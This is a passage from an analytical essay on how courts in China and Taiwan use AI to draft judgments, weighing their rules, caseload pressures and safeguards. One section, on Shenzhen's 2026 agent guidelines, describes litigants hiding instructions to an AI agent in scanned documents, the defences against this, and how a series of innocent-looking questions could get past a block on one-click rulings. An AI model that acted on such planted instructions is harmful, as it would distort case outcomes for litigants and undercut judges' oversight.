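Under Article 5, adjudicating personnel (审判人员) make the decision, the adjudicating body (审判组织) exercises the power to judge, and whoever decided the case (裁判者) ultimately bears the responsibility. The official English translation, the Supreme People's Court's *The Opinions on Regulating and Strengthening the Applications of Artificial Intelligence* (2022), renders these terms as "the judicature", "adjudicative authorities" and "the decision-maker". This wording obscures the distinction between the personnel and the body, which matters in China because the body may be a single judge or a panel, but may also be a committee whose members did not hear the witnesses.

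The last sentence gives all users the right to choose whether to use AI assistance and to stop using it at any time. A judge who distrusts the drafting tool can therefore write the judgment without it, but the Opinions provide no remedy if the judge's superiors insist on the tool. The right does not help defendants, because the user is the judge.

Article 6 requires courts and developers to make the logic a system uses to assist a ruling explainable, testable and verifiable. When a court introduces a tool, users must also get an understandable account of its functions, performance and limits. A court can test a language model fairly well by running it on old cases and counting the mistakes. It is much harder to explain why the model wrote "not credible" in a particular draft, and Spain's requirement of public decision criteria raises the same difficulty.

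### Promotion and restraint in the same document

Only five of the twenty articles set out limiting principles. Most of the others direct courts to build AI systems and use them more.

Article 8 promotes the use of AI in handling cases, including reviewing evidence, searching for similar cases, assisting with rulings in every type of case, and drafting and checking legal documents. Article 9 covers routine work such as sorting electronic files and producing transcripts. Article 10 covers the management of judges, with tools that include deviation warnings, which are automatic notices that a judgment departs from the outcomes of similar cases. Courts should also keep looking for new uses under Article 12, and seek funding and publicise the work under Article 18.

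The SPC also set targets for 2025 and 2030. By 2025, the courts were to have "basically" built a fairly complete system of AI applications that noticeably reduced judges' routine work. By 2030, AI should provide high-level support throughout the judicial process and reduce that work substantially, under principles that society generally accepts. *China* (2025), an overview of AI in criminal justice from Oxford's Blavatnik School of Government, presents the first target as a declaration that every court would use AI by the end of 2025. The Chinese wording is looser, and it would be hard to show that the courts had missed the target.

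Both targets refer to routine work, but the SPC put the drafting of legal documents in Article 8, with evidence and rulings, rather than in Article 9. It evidently did not regard drafting as purely clerical, which makes it harder to defend the spread of drafting tools by arguing that they only take over office work.

Promoting AI everywhere is logically consistent with reserving every decision for people. The practical difficulty is that the Opinions set deadlines for adoption but contain no measure of whether judges remain independent of the output, such as how often they reject a draft.

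Chinese courts have adopted AI widely. According to a 2023 report on court technology cited in Sprick's *AI for China's Courts* (2026), more than 97% of courts used software that automatically supplies similar cases, and 98% used generative AI. The 98% figure looks very high for that year and may include simpler document software. Chen writes in *China's court AI reaches every corner of justice system* that the SPC reported AI had a role in every verdict.

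### The legal force of an SPC opinion

The force of an SPC document depends on its form. Judicial interpretations, which the SPC numbers in its Fa Shi series, have legal force, and judges cite them as a basis for their rulings. The Fa Fa series mostly contains policy and instructions for lower courts. China Justice Observer, which republishes the English translation of the 2022 Opinions, classes them as "judicial policy". As of August 2025, the Blavatnik School of Government found no dedicated national legislation on AI in criminal or court proceedings and described the Opinions as the principal guidance.

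Lower courts have good reasons to follow such a policy, since the SPC supervises their work and chooses which local experiments to extend nationwide. But a defendant's appeal would probably fail if it alleged only that the court had breached Article 5 by relying too much on AI. The defendant would do better to argue that the court got the facts wrong, broke the rules of procedure or gave inadequate reasons, arguments that would also be available if a human clerk had written the draft.

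### Who decides in a Chinese court

A single judge hears simple cases, and a collegial panel, usually of three, hears more serious ones. The court's division heads, vice-presidents and president rank above them. Each court also has an adjudication committee of the president and other senior judges. Under the 2018 revision of the Organic Law of the People's Courts, the committee decides how the law applies in major, difficult or complex cases, and the panel must carry out its decision. The panel is responsible for the facts it reports to the committee, and committee members are responsible for their own opinions and votes.

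Chinese lawyers long complained that cases were decided by people who had not heard them. The official answer is the judicial responsibility system, whose slogan is "let those who hear the case decide, and those who decide bear responsibility". The SPC's 2015 opinions on the system make judges responsible for life for the quality of their cases, within the scope of their duties. They also stopped court leaders from signing off on judgments in cases they had not heard, except those that went to the committee. A judgment now carries the names of the judges who tried the case, so it can be traced to identifiable people even if software wrote most of the text.

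Court leaders kept considerable influence. In sensitive or difficult cases, they may require judges to report to them and may send the case to the adjudication committee, but they may not simply replace the panel's view with their own. Since 2023 the SPC has also encouraged them to read and check judgments before the court issues them, a practice called *yuehe* (阅核). The auxiliary principle therefore keeps the decision with people inside the court, and "the judge decides" is a looser description in China than in Spain.

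Suppose a panel gives the adjudication committee a report based on an AI summary that omits a witness. The committee's members have not seen the witness and may have little reason to open the file, so they are poorly placed to notice the omission. Their decision settles the case and still formally satisfies Article 5, because an authorised human body made it.

Lifetime responsibility gives judges a strong reason to check a draft, but it may also make AI advice attractive. Sprick suggests that judges could find psychological comfort in letting AI "share responsibility" for a hard decision, especially in politically sensitive cases. A judge who follows the tool remains legally responsible but can at least show that the result was ordinary.

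### From filing to draft in Shenzhen

Shenzhen, a technology centre in southern China, has the best-documented drafting system. Its Intermediate People's Court began working with a Chinese AI company in 2023 and assigned eleven judges to the project full time, according to *AI参与深圳超60万件案件审理，司法公正如何保障？* (2026), a report by the business news outlet Yicai (第一财经). Much of the report comes from Liu Zhuang, a legal scholar at the University of Hong Kong who interviewed about twenty judges and developers in 2024. Liu later helped the court write guidelines, so he knows the system well but is not a detached observer.

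The developers fine-tuned an existing Chinese language model on legislation, judicial interpretations, judgments, legal scholarship and answers to judges' legal questions. The system also retrieves current law from official databases. It first handled civil and commercial cases and now also covers administrative and criminal ones.

A fact sheet for Hong Kong legislators, 立法會秘書處's *深圳市使用人工智能輔助政務情況* (2025), lists modules that together cover 85 procedures. Combined with Liu's account, it gives the following sequence:

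| Stage | What the software does | What the judge does |
|---|---|---|
| Filing | Checks the case against the conditions for registration | Reviews the result and decides whether to register the case |
| Reading the file | Organises the documents, summarises the facts and identifies the points in dispute | Checks and corrects the summary |
| Hearing | Supplies relevant rules, an outline of the hearing and possible questions | Runs the hearing and asks the questions |
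| Before drafting | Compares the material and flags doubtful points | Resolves the doubts, confirms the key information and decides the result |
| Drafting | Writes reasons that support the judge's result | Revises the reasons and completes the judgment |

Another module connects the stages, monitors the case's progress and warns of possible problems. Since 2026 the system has also included an AI agent, a program that plans and carries out several steps by itself. A judge can ask it a question, and it works out how to search the case file for an answer.

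The software can transcribe and analyse what the parties say during a hearing as they speak. Newsgd's *China's local judicial systems embrace AI to improve efficiency*, which carries a report by the state news agency Xinhua, gives an example from Fu Luqi, a senior judge. In a complex loan dispute, the system flagged inconsistencies in the agreements and interest rates, and the judge questioned the parties about them. The court then resolved the dispute in a single hearing.

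The order of the last two stages is the main safeguard. The judge decides who wins before the model writes the reasons, so the model's input includes the judge's decision. This should prevent errors like the invented eight-month sentence in Peng and Lei's experiment. A judge who finds for the defendant also gets a draft in the defendant's favour, and doesn't have to rewrite one that favours the other side.

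Liu and Li (2024), in *How do judges use large language models?*, describe the same pattern, in which the judge decides, AI generates the reasons and the judge revises them. They expect it to last because judges bear the responsibility. Liu also told 第一财经 that AI cannot yet judge facts and will not be able to for a long time. That argument is weaker because the models are improving so fast, while the argument from responsibility would hold even if they became excellent at judging facts.

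By the time the judge chooses a result, however, the software has already summarised the facts and identified the issues. If it left out a witness, the judge may reach the wrong result even if the software never drafted a judgment. 陈 and 徐 (2026), in *人工智能司法应用须守住人本底线*, make this point about evidence summaries and rankings of similar cases, which may look like assistance but affect what a judge sees first. They propose regulating AI by the use and legal effect of each output, because the distinction between routine work and judgment does not account for that influence.

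Liu and Li argue that using a model to write reasons for whatever the judge has already decided may also reinforce the judge's errors and biases, although their experiment with real judges gave mixed evidence. Writing reasons is one way a judge discovers that a conclusion does not hold up. If the model can always produce a respectable argument, the judge may never find this out.

Liu is less worried about invented law. Chinese judges base their reasons on legislation instead of earlier judgments, so the system mainly has to retrieve statutes. Liu reports that judges who use it seldom see false ones. But a model can retrieve the correct statute and still add a fact that is not in the file.

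### Launch date and reported results

Development of the system began in 2023, and it went into operation on 28 June 2024. China Daily's *Judiciary embraces AI for efficiency* (2025) gives 2023 as the year it was introduced, but the article also describes results from July to September "following the system's introduction in June", and these match the results that Xinhua reported for 2024.

Most of the published figures come from the court or from official media:

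- **Drafting time:** Xinhua reported in 2024 that preparing a document had gone from an hour to less than five minutes.
- **Judges and caseload:** The same Xinhua report counted 1,173 judges in Shenzhen's two levels of courts and more than 700,000 cases a year, or nearly 600 per judge.
- **Early use:** By March 2025, according to 立法會秘書處, the system had helped judges read 170,000 case files and draft 160,000 judgments. The average time to close a case had fallen by 38 days and the appeal rate by 24%.
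- **Total use:** In June 2026, 第一财经 reported more than 600,000 cases. SRIBD's *Application Guidelines for "Agent Technology" in the Judicial Field*, from a Shenzhen research institute that works with the court, repeats the figure.
- **Output per judge:** The court announced an average of 744 cases per judge in 2025, which was 249 more than in 2024, as Zheng, in *AI helped Shenzhen judges handle cases 50% faster*, reported.

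The five-minute figure probably covers only the time the software takes to prepare the document, because just reading a contested judgment, let alone reviewing it carefully, would take longer.

The last figure, an increase of 249 cases per judge to 744, implies a starting point of 495 in 2024, while Xinhua's numbers give nearly 600. Measured against Xinhua's average, the increase would be about 25% instead of 50%. The two sources may have counted different things, such as cases received and cases closed. Neither comparison separates the effect of AI from the effects of new staff, other reforms or a change in the kinds of cases.

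Liu found that many judges resisted the system at first because they had to learn a new way of working, but most of them changed their minds after trying it. A senior judge who handles complicated company cases valued its ability to keep track of details. Judges who handle small loans were still largely uninterested, because those cases require little reasoning. One judge thought the tool had limited use in both very simple and very complex cases, though some company-law judges disagreed about the complex ones. If these judges' experience is typical, AI must have contributed very little to the judgment in many of the 600,000 cases.

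### National tools

On 15 November 2024 the SPC presented a national legal AI platform built around the Faxin model. The platform had collected 320 million items of legal data by then, according to China Daily's *SPC launches AI-generated platform to help judges, public* (2024). Sprick writes that the model's training data came from four SPC databases, including almost 160 million decisions from China's public judgments website and an internal service that answers legal questions from court staff. The People's Court Press managed the project, and a laboratory at Tsinghua University developed the model with the company ModelBest.

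Accounts differ on how Faxin relates to the Shenzhen system. The Blavatnik School of Government reports that the first Shenzhen version was built on the SPC's model. 第一财经 described the model only as a leading Chinese one that the court and its partner adapted. Shenzhen launched its system more than four months before the SPC presented Faxin. It may have had early access, but the published accounts do not establish that.

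In May 2026 a vice-president of the Shenzhen court announced that the SPC had incorporated the system's functions into its national case-handling platform, "one network". Twenty-three courts were then testing it, and a general roll-out was to follow.

Sprick worries more about who controls such a model than about whether it makes mistakes. Faxin's marketing advertises a "correct political orientation", and the 2022 Opinions require developers and courts to integrate socialist core values into judicial AI from development to use. On this view, a model trained and tested under political supervision could gently steer thousands of judges in the same direction while each remained formally free to disagree. The auxiliary principle does little to prevent this, because it restricts what a machine may decide but doesn't address who designs the advice.

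### Rules and drafts since March 2026

SPC President Zhang Jun presented the court's annual work report to the National People's Congress on 9 March 2026. According to Caixin's *Two Sessions* (2026), he said that AI-assisted trial systems must be developed steadily and prudently, that the technology must remain "assistive", and that only judges can bear judicial responsibility. This rules out blaming the software or its supplier for a wrong judgment, but it does not settle how responsibility is divided when court leaders or an adjudication committee have taken part.

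Two months later the Shenzhen court and three research institutions published much more specific guidelines, *司法领域智能体技术应用指南* (孟 and 刘, 2026). The guidelines are for AI agents, which pose greater risks because they can carry out a chain of tasks without stopping. One danger 孟 and 刘 describe is that a judge orders an agent to "generate the judgment" and skips the fact-finding and legal reasoning. Another is an "automated adjudication chain", in which software handles the evidence and the facts and the judge's responsibility becomes a formality.

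Under the guidelines, the judge must explicitly decide which evidence to accept, what the facts are, which law applies and what the outcome is. Designers must block agents from suggesting rulings or offering "one-click" conclusions, and the system should intercept a judge's request for them. The system must also stop for human confirmation at every key decision. These rules are much stricter than the 2022 Opinions, which only limit the weight of AI output and encourage AI assistance with rulings.

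孟 and 刘 also consider attacks by litigants, who could hide instructions to the agent in a scanned document. The guidelines therefore prohibit courts, in principle, from feeding raw case materials to an agent. Software must first extract the relevant content in a structured form. Courts must also run agents on an isolated network and log everything the agents do.

The guidelines are a reference for courts and developers, and there is no penalty for ignoring them. Their effect depends largely on how well the blocks work. A system can easily intercept "decide this case", but it is much harder to catch a series of innocent-looking questions about whether the defendant's story is consistent, likely and supported by evidence, which together amount to the same request.

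In September 2026 the SPC issued separate opinions on AI, introduced in 最高人民法院's *最高法发布《关于依法审理涉人工智能纠纷案件的意见》* (2026). Their 24 articles mainly cover how courts should resolve disputes about AI, such as claims over cloned voices, self-driving cars and copyright. They do not replace the 2022 Opinions on judges' own use of AI.

The SPC is drafting new opinions on regulating AI-assisted adjudication, and on 20 November 2026 it reported on two meetings about the draft (最高人民法院's *法官主导、技术辅助、提质增效* (2026)). The participants, who included legislators, scholars, lawyers and officials, agreed that judges must lead, that quality comes first, and that courts must never pursue efficiency alone or rush ahead to attract attention. They also wanted the courts to enforce judges' responsibility for their cases and the duty of presidents and division heads to supervise them.

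Some of the participants' proposals point to gaps in the present rules. One was to put the prohibitions in a separate chapter. Another was to test systems for ethical problems before use, monitor them during use and evaluate them afterwards. One participant also asked the SPC to consult more front-line judges, who would have to work under the new rules. Until the SPC adopts the new text, the 2022 Opinions remain the national rule.

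### Caseload and the freedom to disagree

Critics accept the principle that the judge decides but doubt that it can withstand the pressure to close cases. 陈 and 徐 warn that "human-led" adjudication must not be reduced to a formal signature on a machine's conclusion. In their view, judges lead only if they understand the basis for the output, check the key facts and law, and reject the suggestion when necessary. 第一财经 reports similar doubts among some people inside the courts, who fear that software for drafting judgments and guiding opinions could go beyond assistance and in substance influence the independent decision.

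A Shenzhen judge who handles 744 cases a year and works 250 eight-hour days has an average of about two hours and forty minutes for each case, including the file, the hearing, the decision and the judgment. At the 495 cases implied for 2024, the average would be about four hours. These estimates are crude, because clerks do part of the work and many cases are simple or settle. Still, if courts use the time that AI saves mainly to give judges more cases, judges will have little of it left to check what the AI wrote.

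Targets also affect the right to refuse the tool. Article 5 allows a judge to write every judgment by hand, but that judge's output will be compared with that of colleagues who generate drafts in minutes. A vice-president of a court told Liu that AI might make the strong stronger, with skilled users deciding cases faster while others fell behind. Because the system evaluates judges partly on how many cases they close and how quickly, those who refuse the tool could be at a disadvantage.

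State media sometimes present speed as an achievement in itself. Leng (2025), in *AI technologies integrate into Chinese people's daily lives at an accelerating pace*, describes a civil hearing in Hangzhou where the judge reached a verdict after twenty minutes. A language model then drafted the judgment, and the judge reviewed, signed and emailed it. The judge had studied the file beforehand, so the decision may have been sound. But the file came with the system's analysis, and Leng does not say how long the judge spent reviewing the draft.

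The courts reply that human control is built into the process. Zhao Juhua, president of the Shenzhen court, told Xinhua that judges review and modify AI material, make the ruling and bear the responsibility, while the system keeps the process traceable. *Chinese Supreme Court judge says AI efficient in assisting courts* (Yoo, 2025) reported that Liu Guixiang, a judge of the SPC, made a similar argument while acknowledging risks of bias, poor transparency and privacy leaks. The November 2026 consensus against one-sided efficiency is the SPC's most direct response to the worry about volume, but it is not yet a binding rule.

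Liu Zhuang also argues that courts would do better to give judges a secure AI tool, because many already use commercial chatbots privately, which risks false output and leaked case data. This is a good argument for supplying an official system, but a less persuasive one for combining it with ever higher caseloads.

The reported fall in appeals is the best evidence the courts have offered that quality did not suffer. Judgments may be better or more clearly explained, but losing parties may also be accepting wrong results because the reasons are fluent. To distinguish between these explanations, someone would have to compare a sample of judgments with the case files, ideally without knowing which ones AI had drafted.

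Outsiders cannot easily do this. Chinese courts published 19.2 million judgments online in 2020 but only about 5 million in 2023, before the number rose to nearly 11 million in 2025. Liu wants the courts to publish all judgments so that the public can supervise the system. Publication would also help researchers find repeated wording and inconsistent results.

### The drink-driving case in Shenzhen

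The driver with the brandy bottle could well encounter this system, since it now handles criminal cases. After the prosecutor files the case, the software organises the indictment and the evidence. In a good summary, the main dispute would be whether the driver drank before or after parking at 22:10.

Guidance that China's SPC and other agencies issued in December 2023 allows a court to rely on a later alcohol test if the driver deliberately drank after an accident to escape liability. The judge may therefore have to decide why the driver drank the brandy as well as when. A system that retrieves this guidance would be useful because it might suggest asking how full the bottle was, who drank the wine at dinner, and whether the driver expected the police.

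Before drafting, the judge has to confirm the key information. "The restaurant printed a bill at 21:40 that included a bottle of wine" is safe to confirm, but "The defendant had wine with dinner" is a finding of fact, and the friend's statement contradicts it. If the software lists the two together, a hurried judge could make the most important finding in the case while seeming only to check data. The 2026 guidelines are meant to prevent this by requiring the judge to make each substantive finding explicitly.

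The judge then chooses the result. If it is a conviction, the model will write that the friend had a motive to help and that the brandy story came suspiciously late. If it is an acquittal, the model will write that the friend's account is consistent with the open bottle and that the prosecution has not excluded later drinking. Either draft takes a few minutes, and both may read well. The Shenzhen judge can acquit without any extra typing, unlike the Spanish judge who asks for a draft before deciding.

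The danger is that the judge can adopt either draft without much difficulty. Suppose the judge convicts on a first impression, mainly because such stories are usually false. A judge who had to write the reasons unaided might struggle to explain away the friend's statement and reconsider the conviction. The model will write a sentence dismissing the statement, and the judge has to notice that it does so too easily.

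A division head who reviews the judgment before it goes out will see the same sentence. Article 5 also lets the division head consult the AI summary of the file, but if that summary lists the dinner wine as a confirmed fact, it will agree with the judgment.

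## Taiwan's drafting of criminal judgments inside the courts' own systems

On 27 August 2023 the Judicial Yuan, the branch of government that administers Taiwan's courts, announced a tool for drafting judgments. As in Shenzhen's system, the judge would choose the verdict and software would then write the judgment. Lawyers and civil groups objected, the Judicial Yuan cut the planned pilot to one offence in two courts, and the project later stalled.

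Taiwanese courts have since described AI tools that they run on their own machines, mostly for civil, family and enforcement work. It is much less clear which AI tools, if any, criminal judges now use to draft judgments.

### The 2023 plan

The Judicial Yuan developed the system with Chunghwa Telecom, Taiwan's largest telecommunications company. An anonymous source told the Taipei Times in August 2023 that the system used the language model mT5 and had been trained on rulings, precedents and legal terms dating from 1996 to 2021. Google published mT5, which covers about a hundred languages, in 2020. Half of the model processes the input and the other half generates the output, which suits a task like turning an indictment into a judgment.

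The accounts of the model do not fully agree. Welch, in *Taiwan's AI Courts + Taipei Meetup Sept 5*, a newsletter article from about the same time, cites a Judicial Yuan policy report as conceding that Chunghwa's model relied on GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI model from a different family. Either model would be several generations behind what a court could install today, so any errors it made would be weak evidence about a current tool. The design is still worth studying, because a court could divide the work between judge and software in the same way with a much better model.

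The Judicial Yuan started with drink-driving and aiding fraud because these cases involve relatively simple facts and only one charge, according to *Taiwan Courts to Introduce AI-Assisted Judgment Drafting*, a November 2023 account by the law firm Winkler Partners. That is fair for most drink-driving cases, but aiding fraud is harder to judge. The defendant has typically handed a bank account to someone who used it to collect victims' money, and the main question at trial is whether the defendant realised what the account was for.

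Drink-driving was also the offence where AI drafting could save the most work. The Taipei Times source said that it made up a quarter of criminal judges' cases, and that their monthly load had risen from 56.1 cases in 2013 to 59.67 in 2022. Winkler Partners give somewhat lower shares based on prosecutions, with 21.4% of criminal cases in 2020 (40,800 prosecutions) and 17.9% in 2021 (29,802).

The Judicial Yuan planned to extend the model to more kinds of cases. The head of its information office, Lai Wuzhi, expected judges to use it for drug cases by December 2023 and for traffic damages and debt clearance in 2024. The policy report, published in July 2023, also listed theft, hit-and-run and loan repayment as areas with many repetitive cases. Welch complains that the report moved from a short history of AI straight to implementation without discussing any risks of using generative AI in judicial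 decisions.

### The judge's choices and the program's draft

The judge would have started from an "auto-generate" option in the courts' software for writing judgments. Before the program wrote anything, the judge had to specify whether the defendant was guilty, whether the defendant had confessed or denied the charge, and which legal provisions applied.

There was at least one more choice, which the two English accounts describe differently. The Taipei Times describes it as whether the *corpus delicti* is met, meaning whether there is enough evidence that a crime occurred. Winkler Partners describe it as "whether the facts of the crime are cited in the indictment". Both may be loose translations of an option to adopt the prosecutor's statement of facts by reference, which Taiwanese law already allows in simple cases.

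The program would then produce a complete draft with the opening, the verdict and sentence, the facts, the reasons and the legal citations. A judge satisfied with the draft could enter it into the system as the judgment straight away.

Under this design the judge decides on guilt first, so the software can't produce a conviction when the judge meant to acquit unless the judge misses a plain contradiction. But the published lists of choices do not include the sentence, which the program was to estimate from past cases. Sentencing is a core judicial task, and here the judge would see the program's figure first and then decide whether to change it.

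The training period made this worse. In January 2022 the legislature raised the maximum prison term for ordinary drink-driving from two years to three. A model trained on rulings up to 2021 would have learned only from prison terms set under the old limit. The developers could have corrected for the change, but neither account mentions a correction.

### Two real drink-driving judgments

A short-form judgment that the Changhua District Court (臺灣彰化地方法院) issued in March 2025 shows how little a judge has to write in a routine conviction. The court covered the facts and the evidence in one sentence, which adopted the prosecutor's document and attached it. Nearly everything else concerned the penalty. The judge noted a breath-alcohol reading of 0.27 milligrams per litre, a collision that injured someone, a confession, a settlement with a witness, and a previous conviction more than 24 years earlier.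 The judge imposed two months' imprisonment, which the defendant could convert into a fine.

The judge had already copied the facts from the prosecutor, which saved the time a drafting tool might have saved there. The tool could help with the remaining text, but most of it explains why this defendant got two months. In the simplest cases, the clerical part is already very short.

An indictment can leave out facts even when the defendant admits everything. In a case that the Pingtung District Court (臺灣屏東地方法院) decided in December 2024, the indictment gave the time and place of the drinking as unknown. The court found that the defendant had drunk sorghum liquor at home from about ten in the evening until some time before noon the next day, then driven with an alcohol level of at least 0.25 milligrams per litre, the criminal limit. A draft based on the indictment would probably have repeated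 "unknown". The omission did little harm in this case because nobody disputed the offence, but in the case of the driver with the brandy bottle, the whole dispute is about when the drinking took place.

### The driver with the brandy bottle

Suppose the 2023 tool had been available to the judge in that case. The driver denies the charge, so the judge selects "denial" and the drink-driving provision, then has to choose between guilty and not guilty.

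If the judge selects guilty, the draft must give reasons for rejecting the brandy story. Taiwanese judgments often dismiss such accounts as an attempt to escape responsibility, and a model trained on 25 years of them would readily produce that wording. The friend's statement is a bigger problem, because the draft could not address it if the prosecutor left it out of the indictment and the program read nothing else. The judge would have to notice the omission and write that paragraph, since a Taiwanese court must give reasons for rejecting evidence in the defendant's favour. Signing the draft unchanged would give the driver a good ground of appeal.

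An acquittal might come out worse. The judge would acquit because the prosecution had not ruled out that the driver drank only after driving, which is different from finding that the driver told the truth, and no option on the published lists expresses the judge's reason. The model would also have had few acquittals to learn from. Welch gives Taiwan's criminal conviction rate as 96.7% in 2016, so if the training set had a similar mix, about one judgment in thirty was an acquittal. The program could still fill in the standard parts of an acquittal, but the judge would probably have to write most of the reasoning.

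The judge in this example is as free to acquit as the judge in Shenzhen, and chooses the result before seeing any text. Acquitting takes extra work because the acquittal draft is poor. A stronger model with access to the whole file would reduce that extra work considerably.

### Objections from lawyers and civil groups

The Taipei Times reported that the Taiwan Bar Association, the Judicial Reform Foundation and other groups objected to the system at a press conference on 26 September 2023. The groups asked the Judicial Yuan to explain the system to the public before using it.

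The Judicial Yuan had advertised a tool that would use the indictment to "instantly analyze criminal facts and evidence". The groups' most important objection was that a program cannot analyse the evidence in a case if it works only from indictments and past judgments and does not read the file. This seems right, even for a perfect model.

The groups also objected to the order of work that was supposed to protect the judge's role, because the judge would click on a few options and the machine would supply the reasons, possibly with errors that the judge could not detect. The Judicial Yuan regarded the judge's choice of verdict as proof that the judge decided, but the groups thought a decision was only partly the judge's if its reasons came from somewhere else.

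They asked how Chunghwa Telecom had built the training database, whether the company or the Judicial Yuan stored it, how the company would deal with gaps and bias in the data, and who would be liable if something went wrong. They proposed letting lawyers, prosecutors and others examine the database. They also feared that the system might not accurately record what a judge had changed in a draft. Without such a record, nobody could later tell whether the judge had reviewed the draft carefully or just signed it.

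Winkler Partners report that some legislators feared a "guilty judgement generator". That fear partly overlooks the design, which required the judge to select the verdict. Other critics argued that many past judgments were wrong, so a model trained on them would repeat the mistakes. This objection is stronger, but it applies mainly to reasoning and sentencing, since the judge chose the verdict.

The groups made a weaker argument when they said that no court system anywhere yet used AI to help judges draft rulings. Welch mentions a Colombian judge who had used ChatGPT earlier that year in a decision about a child's health care. Taiwan would have been early but not alone, and being first would not in itself have been a reason to stop.

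### The postponed trial

The Judicial Yuan answered the groups the day after their press conference. According to Winkler Partners' summary, it said that the system generates only a draft, while judges find the facts and make the final decision. The groups had asked how that principle would work in practice. The reply restated the principle, which they had not disputed.

The Judicial Yuan then made some concessions. On 6 October it announced that it was preparing reference guidelines and carefully assessing when to launch the system. By the start of November it had moved the trial run from September to November, dropped cases of aiding fraud, and limited the run to drink-driving cases in two district courts, Shilin in Taipei and Tainan in the south.

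What happened next is poorly documented. Liu Ying-Ting's master's thesis at National Chengchi University, *生成式人工智慧於司法文書撰擬之應用界限* (2026), refers to the "suspension" (暫緩) of the drafting system. The Chinese word can mean either halting a project or postponing it before it begins, so it is uncertain whether judges in Shilin and Tainan ever used the system on real cases.

No results of a trial seem to be public, and there are no published figures for the time the tool saved, the number of drafts judges rejected, or the errors they found. The only report of how it performed is the anonymous source's remark that judges were happy with the preliminary results. The source apparently knew the project from inside and made the remark before the planned trial. The episode doesn't show that the tool failed or that the safeguard worked, since nobody outside the courts can say whether judges received any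 drafts or what they did with them.

### The missing description of a current criminal system

In July 2023, the Judicial Yuan made automatic draft judgments a policy goal and wanted to extend them to more types of case. But its *Policy Plans for 2026*, which it approved in August 2025, do not list an AI tool for drafting judgments. Their information projects include better software for trials and administration, less work for clerks, protection against data leaks and a "zero-trust" security design, in which the network checks every user and device, even those already inside it. For criminal cases, the plans provide for renewing the sentencing information system, which gives judges data on past penalties.

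The Judicial Yuan may have a pilot project, which an outline of annual plans could easily omit. But a defendant would have difficulty finding out whether a Taiwanese criminal court now drafts judgments on its own machines. There is no clear public account of when such a system launched, which offences it covers, what model it uses, or whether it reads the full file or only the indictment. Information is also missing on what the judge has to decide before the draft appears and whether the program proposes a sentence, the two facts that matter most for the judge's role.

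It is therefore safer to describe on-premises drafting in Taiwan's criminal courts as an aim than as an established practice. Even for the 2023 system, the groups could not find out whether the contractor or the Judicial Yuan held the data.

### The Judicial Yuan's reference guidelines

The guidelines that the Judicial Yuan promised in October 2023 now exist. *正確使用AI 司法機關推模型指引規範* (蘇, 2026), a Central News Agency report of 29 August, gives their title, which translates as "Reference Guidelines for the Use of Artificial Intelligence Systems by the Judicial Yuan and Its Subordinate Agencies", and summarises the main rule.

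The guidelines classify AI systems as tools that assist trials and limit them to helping the judge find material, summarising and analysing it, and improving workflow. The judge must personally weigh the evidence, find the facts, apply the law and decide the sentence.

This covers the core judicial tasks one by one and requires the judge to do them "personally" (親自), whereas a committee's decision can satisfy China's auxiliary principle. Read strictly, the Taiwanese wording would also stop a judge from leaving the assessment of the evidence to an assistant who then relies on AI. That could happen, because some judges' assistants already draft judgments although this is not among their duties, as the Judicial Reform Foundation told the Central News Agency in June 2026.

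That list of permitted functions does not include drafting. If the list is exhaustive, as "limited to" suggests, it excludes a tool like the one from 2023, which wrote the facts and the reasons and proposed a penalty. A broader reading could treat a draft as a kind of summary or as part of the workflow. Taiwanese courts seem to accept the broader reading at least for minor documents, since they are openly testing tools that draft orders. The strict reading makes better sense for criminal judgments, because a judge can hardly find the facts in person by approving a machine's statement of them, unless the judge has first worked through the evidence independently.

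The date of the guidelines is uncertain, but the evidence suggests the first half of 2026, though an earlier version may have existed. The Judicial Yuan was still writing them in October 2023. In April 2026 the president of the Taichung District Court spoke of a transitional period before the rules were complete, and in June the same court promised to follow the Judicial Yuan's guidelines strictly. Liu Ying-Ting's thesis, finished at about the same time, also discusses guidelines on use.

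The Judicial Yuan titled the guidelines a "reference" and issued them by official letter, which is how a Taiwanese authority sends instructions and advice to the bodies under it. They are not a statute and, like the SPC's Opinions, would probably not support an appeal on their own. The Judicial Yuan can choose which software to install, but it could not easily make the guidelines much stricter by letter, because Taiwan's constitution protects judges from interference in their trials, including by the administration of the courts.

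### Nantou's offline tools

The clearest example of AI on a Taiwanese court's own machines is at the Nantou District Court in central Taiwan. Zheng Shunfu (鄭順福), a presiding judge there, presented the court's tools to colleagues in Taichung on 2 June 2026. The Taichung court described them in a press release the same day, *響應司法數位轉型* (2026).

Nantou has two groups of tools. Those in the first group run on a single computer without any internet connection:

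- **Collaboration platform:** produces review sheets for new civil cases, letters of inquiry, and records of civil and labour mediation.
- **Family mediation:** produces the record of a mediation.
- **De-identification:** removes details that identify people.
- **Photographs:** arranges pictures from an inspection of evidence on the page.
- **Page numbers:** numbers the pages automatically.

Some of these "generators", as the press release calls them, may not use a language model. Numbering pages doesn't require one, and a template can produce a mediation record. The press release does not specify which generators use AI. Their main security feature is that they run on computers with no network connection, so they cannot send a family's mediation record to anyone.

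The second group needs more computing power and runs on what the court calls an on-premises AI PC, on an isolated part of the network that the court controls. In June this machine was still being tested on drawing up inheritance charts, reading land registry extracts, scheduling auctions, and preparing orders that change or cancel the seizure of a debtor's wages or bank deposits. The system organises the information and helps staff produce official letters and draft rulings.

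A "ruling" in this sense (裁定) mostly deals with procedural or enforcement matters, while a judgment (判決) decides whether the defendant is guilty or who wins the lawsuit. Nantou's system does draft court decisions, but the published list contains nothing like a criminal conviction.

In one test that could easily matter in criminal cases, the AI computer also analyses video for the formal inspection of evidence, a task that can take a judge or an assistant hours. Suppose a camera outside the flats filmed the driver with the brandy bottle getting out of the car. The software might report that the driver "staggers" when the driver trips on the kerb. That mistake would support the neighbour's account that the driver looked unsteady at 22:10, before any brandy at home. The judge could correct it by watching the clip for a minute or two. With forty hours of footage, the judge depends on the software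 to point to the right minute and is unlikely to find a scene it missed.

Other courts are interested. By May 2026, the Taichung court had invited the judge and a team of assistants from Nantou, and had sent civil enforcement staff to see the tools. In China, by contrast, the SPC takes over a local system and extends it across the country. Taiwan's approach lets the judges who do the work shape the tools, but the courts may end up with different software and safeguards.

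### The limits of local hosting

Nantou's arrangement keeps wage records and details of family disputes inside the court and gives the court control over the model, but the court must also maintain it. Because the model is isolated, someone has to add the text of each new statute. A small court could miss an update such as the 2022 change in Taiwan's drink-driving penalties, and staff who trust the model because it is secure may not think to check whether it is current.

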